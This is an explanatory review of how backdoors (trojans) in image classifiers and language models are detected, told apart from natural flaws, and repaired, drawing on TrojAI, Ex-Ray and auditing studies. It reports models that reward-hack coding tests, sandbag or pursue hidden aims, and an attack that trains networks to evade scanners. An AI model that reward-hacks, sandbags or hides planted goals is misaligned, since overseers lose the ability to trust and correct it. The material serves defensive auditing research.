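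Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it was given. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics showed that the model was responding to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the attempts in which the agent could use plain text completion without help, it never did. The inspector has to notice a clue and follow it up, so measuring whether a tool produces one is not enough. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current agents may do better.

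Some failures may also be due to weak planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 models from the second, smaller set that comes with *AuditBench*. Only seven showed the documented behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts designed to bring it out.

Egler and colleagues tested an agent on a task closer to ordinary trojan inspection, because it had both the training data and the model, and some models were harmless. The agent investigated eight maliciously trained models and five benign ones 20 times each, each time giving a risk score. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is one false alarm in 100 benign investigations. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. The result therefore depends heavily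 on one unusual investigation, and five benign models are too few to show how often the agent would wrongly flag an honest customer.

The agent did much better with the training data alone (ROC-AUC 0.849) than when it could only question the models (0.563, not much better than chance), so a person with access to both should probably start with the data.

An agent's findings can also depend on its setup. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used one model to invent test situations for another and had a panel of models score the results from 1 to 10. Giving the auditing model records of earlier tests raised the average score for reward hacking from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case. Giving it a short summary of the earlier test instead of the records had much the same effect. The inspected model was the same throughout, so a low score may only mean that the auditor didn't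 try the right situations.

### Comparing the tasks

The success rates in these studies measure different things, and the share of models with a planted fault explains part of the difference.

| Study | Inspector | Task | Models with a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 people with the full tool | Trojaned or clean? | Not given | 89% right |
| Casper and colleagues, survey | 100 people per method | Which of eight triggers? | All | 49% right with the best method |
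| Casper and colleagues, contest | 5 specialist entries | Name the trigger | All | 15 of 20 right |
| Marks and colleagues | 4 teams | Name the hidden aim | All | 3 teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1 team | Sandbagging or benign? | 2 of 5 | 1 right, then 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 1 person with an agent | Saboteur or benign? | 3 of 5 | 5 right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent | Name the behaviour in ten guesses | All | 35.5% to 58.0% |
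| Egler and colleagues | Agent | Malicious or benign? | 8 of 13 | 56.2% caught, 1% false alarms |

The survey's 49% is a better result than the 52% Sun's participants scored with saliency maps, because it is almost four times what guessing would give, while 52% on a yes-or-no question is probably no better than guessing. Naming a hidden aim without a list of options is harder still, since a random guess would almost never be right.

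When every model has a fault, an inspector can keep looking until something turns up and never has to declare a model clean. A buyer does have to decide whether a model is clean, and most models a buyer sees probably are. The sandbagging team's three false alarms show what can happen when people expect to find something. The team also faced opponents who were trying to mislead it, so its result is a poor estimate for models that nobody has disguised.

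People and AI agents investigated the same model only in the hidden-aim challenge, and even that comparison is uncertain because there were few human teams. All of these studies used planted faults, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

### When people rely on AI help

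A person and an AI agent can divide the work, but the person may then stop checking. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* with 71 people who tried to make shopping chatbots misbehave. The study did not involve trojans. Each person worked both with and without AI agents that suggested what to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports.

With help, 14.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.0% without it, and people tried a wider range of approaches. But the suggestions could also narrow what a person tried next. Participants often accepted the agent's draft report and its assessment of the chatbot's answers with few changes.

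In Sun's tool, the user looks at the pictures and decides which spots are suspicious. If an agent marked the spots and the user merely approved them, an attacker who could fool the agent would usually fool the user too. That would weaken the argument that a person protects against attacks on an automatic detector. Having the person record a judgement before seeing the agent's would reduce this risk.

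## Telling a trojan from an ordinary flaw, and what to do next

A scanner alarm, or a patch that changes a model's answers, shows that the model has a weakness but doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Models trained on clean data have weaknesses too, and some respond to a small patch much as a trojaned model does.

### Ordinary flaws that look like trojans

A badly trained class is the easiest flaw to recognise. If a classifier already confuses two kinds of sign, almost any change to a picture can change its answer from one to the other. The inspector can check each class's accuracy on clean images and see which wrong answers are common.

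An adversarial example is harder to rule out. A scanner that searches for triggers is in effect also searching for adversarial examples, and it may produce a patch that works only on the images used in the search. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *EX-RAY* that this happens more when there are few images. TrojAI's fourth round supplied 2 to 5 clean images, while earlier rounds had supplied 10 to 20, and the scanner they used, ABS, had its highest false alarm rate in that round. A patch that fools a model on half of all images has a one in eight chance of working on all three of three random images, but only about a one in a million chance of working on all twenty of twenty. The inspector should therefore test a suspected trigger on images that the search didn't use.

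A natural trojan can pass that test. In one clean model, Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked like a junco's eyes and beak. Two of the signs that a clean TrojAI model had to tell apart were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a patch resembling one of the symbols, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as trojaned.

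The size of the patch doesn't distinguish a trojan from an ordinary flaw. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models as trojaned.

A natural trojan may make a model unsafe to use even though the supplier didn't plant it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural trojans in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while existing scanners found at most 65. They consider natural trojans as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both.

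### What TrojAI found about natural trojans

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as trojaned. Across the first 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

They compared the training settings of the wrongly flagged models with those of random groups of clean models. The wrongly flagged models tended to have had more training on adversarial examples. This is surprising, because such training was meant to reduce false alarms, and ABS did raise fewer of them in round 3, when this training was introduced. One possible explanation is that a model trained to ignore tiny changes can still be fooled by larger ones, which look more like triggers. In round 5, half of the wrongly flagged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one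 of 11 datasets. These patterns didn't appear in every round, and the researchers tested many settings, so some differences may be due to chance.

The next experiment tested whether clean models have trigger-like weaknesses. For clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from round 11, the researchers optimised patches of three sizes, both on the sign and in the background. Large patches worked well on both kinds of model. Small patches on the sign, which most resembled the real triggers, sometimes had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% on trojaned models. In many of these cases, the optimisation had rediscovered the trojan. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of the highly successful patches made the model predict the planted target class.

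After the researchers set aside patches linked to planted triggers, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. So for classifiers like these, a small patch that works on nearly all new images is good evidence of a planted trojan. But 80% isn't a general cut-off, since the junco patch came close to it in a clean model.

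Some natural weaknesses have nothing to do with patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate football pitches with schools. A military base could then build a pitch to disguise itself in aerial photographs. To find such weaknesses, they compare a model's error rates on one class under two conditions:

z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here p and p′ are the error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for all the images combined. Suppose a classifier misreads 40 of 200 stop signs photographed at dusk and 10 of 200 photographed at noon. The rates are 20% and 5%, and z is 4.5, far more than chance would normally produce.

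In a satellite-image classifier, the largest time-of-day difference for military sites was between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and all others (z = −14.3). The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, which exaggerates the score, though chance alone is very unlikely to explain a value this large. They haven't yet tested whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms.

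There is much less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues found very little earlier work on natural trojans, and their own experiments used planted ones. In one comparison with five prompts per trigger, attention to the trigger was higher in a trojaned model than in a clean one. Nobody has shown that this difference would distinguish a planted trojan from a natural one.

### Ex-Ray compares the trigger with the target class

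Liu and colleagues' method, Ex-Ray, checks triggers that another scanner has found. The idea is that a natural trigger adds features of the target class, as the junco's beak does, while a planted one usually adds something unrelated. For a trigger that turns stop signs into speed limits, Ex-Ray works as follows:

1. Take clean images of both signs and record their feature maps in a late layer.
2. Find the smallest set of feature maps that separates the two classes. Exchanging these maps between a stop sign and a speed limit sign must exchange the network's answers too.
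3. Do the same with stop signs and copies of them that carry the trigger. This gives the feature maps through which the trigger works.
4. Compare the two sets. If they overlap a lot, the trigger is natural.
5. If they don't, try each set in the other's place. The trigger still counts as natural if both sets exchange the answers in more than 80% of cases.

If every trigger the scanner found is natural, Ex-Ray reports the model as clean.

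In mathematical terms, g is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h is the rest. A mask M gives each feature map a number from 0 (keep) to 1 (exchange). For a stop sign x and a speed limit sign y, step 2 looks for the smallest M that satisfies

h(g(x)(1 − M) + g(y)M) = "speed limit"

h(g(y)(1 − M) + g(x)M) = "stop"

Both conditions are needed because a patch can change the answer by hiding features of the stop sign or by adding features of a speed limit sign. In one clean model, masks that met only the first condition shared a single feature map, which would have made a natural trigger look planted.

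If M₁ is the mask from step 2 and M₂ the one from step 3, the trigger is natural when

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. An invented example with five feature maps shows the difference:

| Mask | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign and speed limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Natural trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
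| Planted trigger | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The natural trigger's overlap with the first row is 1.5 out of a possible 1.5 (100%), while the planted trigger's is 0.2 out of a possible 1.7 (12%).

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS and tested it on the TrojAI training models.

| Round and trigger | Trojaned models found: ABS | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
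| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms, but also discarded 15% to 30% of the trojans that ABS found. With Neural Cleanse, it cut false alarms from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127, which raised accuracy from 48.3% to 73.2%. Ex-Ray helped SRI International's classifier much less, raising its accuracy from 85.8% to 88.2%, because it already made few false alarms. On the sealed test for round 4, ABS had a ROC-AUC of 0.549 alone and 0.902 with Ex-Ray.

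The test fails when a planted trigger resembles the target class. In one trojaned model, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or white border, and the trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural. The test can also mistake an ordinary flaw for a trojan when two classes are so similar that an arbitrary smudge changes the model's answer, because the smudge doesn't resemble either class.

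An attacker can create the first problem deliberately by training the network to represent triggered images like ordinary images of the target class. Against the strongest workable version of this attack, ABS and Ex-Ray still caught the trojaned model but also flagged 65% of the clean ones. The attack lowered the trojaned model's clean accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice. A milder version lowered accuracy by only two points and still produced false alarms on 20% of clean models.

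### How many alarms are right

TrojAI's half-trojaned test sets make alarms look more reliable than they would be where trojans are rare. If a company scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones gives 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 8% are right. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

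where π is the share of models that are trojaned, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. An inspector usually has to guess π.

When trojans are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters more than catching every trojan. On the round 2 polygon models, ABS alone caught 92% of trojaned models and flagged 39% of clean ones. If 1% of models were trojaned, only about 2% of the models it flagged would be trojaned. Adding Ex-Ray lowered the detection rate to 72% and the false-alarm rate to 3.4%, so about 17% of flagged models would be trojaned.

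Running a second detector on the flagged models also helps. If it had the same 90% and 10% rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 45% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because detectors often make the same mistakes, as the 126 wrongly flagged TrojAI models show.

If 1% of models are trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be right. Even confirming such a low rate is difficult, because the detector would have to check about 330 clean models without a false alarm to give 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.9%, and the round 3 test set had only 144.

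### When a detector's record doesn't apply

Reese and colleagues tested how well detectors carry over to other models by running the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds, all of which were traffic-sign classifiers. One team's round 3 detector did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Purdue's detectors became more general over time, and some of its round 4 submissions also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

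The researchers also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns peculiarities of the models it was trained on instead of general signs of trojans. Several of Purdue's early round 4 submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test models. The next version did worse on the training models but better on the test models, and it passed the round. The researchers found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, since the scores they compared were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set.

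Other analyses found that detectors worked fairly well on new network designs and datasets but were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs, which a buyer rarely knows. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than using those from a single team in both rounds the researchers analysed.

A detector that works well on reliable trojans can miss those with a low attack success rate (ASR). These less reliable trojans can still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. If a trigger works 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 99%.

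Reese and colleagues tested detectors on models whose trojans had been too unreliable for the official rounds. For question-answering models, ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, even though most of these trojans were far weaker than the official ones. Results were much worse for language models. Four detectors with perfect scores on the official test set varied widely on 12 models with an attack success rate below 95%, and the worst performed close to chance. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but a language model that passes such a scan could easily have an unreliable trojan.

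### Choosing what to do after an alarm

Rejecting the model is the safest choice when a good replacement is available. The company in the example would discard 99 clean models to avoid 9 trojaned ones. That may be acceptable for small classifiers that cost little to replace, but not for a large language model that the company has spent months adapting.

If rejecting the model is too expensive, the inspector can gather more evidence, for example by testing the suspected trigger on new images, trying the same patch on a clean model of the same design, or running a detector that works on a different principle. If the training data are available, finding examples with the trigger and the wrong label would be much stronger evidence than another high detector score. Proving that someone put them there on purpose would also require records of where the data came from.

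An owner who finds poisoned examples can remove them and train a new model, as with the German traffic signs. This is usually better than repairing the old model if the owner can afford the training and has found enough of the poison.

Filtering inputs lets the owner keep using the model while investigating. One TrojAI team altered clean inputs in many ways, recorded how the model's outputs changed, and rejected any new input whose outputs changed differently. Another team blurred images to remove the fine detail in many triggers, but blurring would probably do little against a trigger that is a colour filter. Every input has to be checked, and rejecting legitimate ones may be disruptive or dangerous in a system such as a car.

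### How well repair works

Changing a model so that a trigger stops working seems to be easier for planted trojans than for natural ones. Liu and colleagues took five clean and five trojaned image classifiers and trained each to give the right answer when a discovered trigger was present. They then measured how large a patch a scanner needed to fool the model again. For planted trojans, the average size rose from 19 to 97, while accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. For natural ones, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. A natural trojan may depend on features that the model needs to classify ordinary images.

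TrojAI teams tried several kinds of repair. SEAM trains the model on randomly labelled clean data until it forgets both its normal task and the trojan, then restores the normal task with a few correct labels. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media that distillation is a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.

SRI's best method for image classifiers, PSMA, uses a separate network to examine the classifier's activations for each input. The network can reject the input or correct the activations. The table compares both versions to pruning, which removes some of the model's weights.

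| Method | ASR afterwards | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Fidelity combines the reduction in ASR with the accuracy that remains. Reese and colleagues also give 0.94 for the last result, but either figure is excellent. However, SRI trained PSMA on 288 similar classifiers, half of them trojaned, and an inspector with one unfamiliar model would have no such training set. SRI also gave PSMA 300 clean reference images. In a separate test, the ASR rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source.

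Repairing language models was much less successful. NIST tested methods on 21 models, and the published averages imply that 12 were trojaned and 9 were clean. For a clean model, fidelity measures only how much ability the model keeps. An entry that changed nothing would therefore score 0 on the trojaned models and 1 on the clean ones, an average of 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. NIST had aimed for ASRs of 50%, 80% and 95% before repair, so the improvement was probably small.

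One entry reduced the ASR to 41%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but it did so by ruining the models. They scored 25% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan is still unsolved. Current methods can weaken it, but the model's owner can't be sure that none of it remains.

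### Newer repairs for language models

Recent methods are more promising, though most assume that the owner has information an inspector may lack. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it into any prompt. Its demanding goal is for the repaired model to answer a triggered prompt as the original would have answered it without the trigger.

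In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known trojan could also remove unknown ones. They used six language models and eight trojans, each with a trigger of three unusual words. To remove a trojan, they inserted its trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there.

In one model with eight billion parameters, removing a trojan that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone didn't have this effect. Removing one trojan worked best at suppressing another when both removals required similar changes to the model's activations. But trojans that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds, with an average attack success rate near 100%.

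Bouger and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could plant harmless trojans and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's trojans too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) describes a similar method, Locphylax, which plants known triggers to draw the model's trojans together and then trains the model to give normal answers again. Locphylax reduced the average ASR to 4.41% and kept clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original. The fixed-sentence results are a reason to test such a method on many kinds of trojan before relying on it.

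The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) compared teams' repairs on six language tasks. The score was the geometric mean of usefulness and trojan suppression, so a method that ruined the model would score badly. The winning team scored 90.98, compared with 87.45 for models trained on clean data and 81.15 for a simple baseline that averaged the weights of several trojaned models. On the hardest task, the winner scored only 76.21. According to the challenge's *Starter Kit*, teams received three trojaned models for each task. Averaging can dilute a trojan that only one of the models has, but a buyer usually has just one model.

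The way researchers measure ASR can also make a repair look better than it is. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a test may check only for the exact planted response. If a trojan makes the model refuse with "I am sorry", and the repaired model still refuses but with "We are sorry", the test counts the trojan as gone. Testers should read a sample of the answers and compare them with answers to the same prompts without the trigger.

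### Keeping a record of the inspection

Another person can judge an inspection only if the inspector records enough detail to repeat it. NIST's repair dataset is a useful model, because each language model comes with its configuration, training settings, MMLU scores and 100 test prompts. An inspector of a purchased model may not have all of this, but can record:

- **The model:** its source, version and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
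- **The materials:** which training data, clean inputs and reference models were available, and where they came from.
- **The detectors:** their versions, settings and raw scores, the cut-off for an alarm, and the models used to choose it.
- **The search:** how many classes or prompts the inspector tried, including searches that found nothing.
- **The suspected trigger:** the exact patch or text, the results on new inputs, and the results of control tests.
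- **Other explanations:** the accuracy of each affected class, any comparison with a clean model, and how closely the trigger resembles the target class.
- **The decision:** who made it and why, what they changed, and the test results before and after any repair.

The inspector should choose the cut-off before seeing the model's score. Otherwise, they could easily pick one that confirms a suspicion. A patch found after thousands of searches is also more likely to be a fluke than one found after ten.

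An entry that reads "trojan found, 94% confidence" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. In a better entry, the inspector would record that a yellow square made the network classify 180 of 200 new stop signs as "120 km/h", that a blue square did so for 4, and that the yellow square did so for 6 on a clean network of the same design. The reviewer could then repeat all three tests with the saved files.
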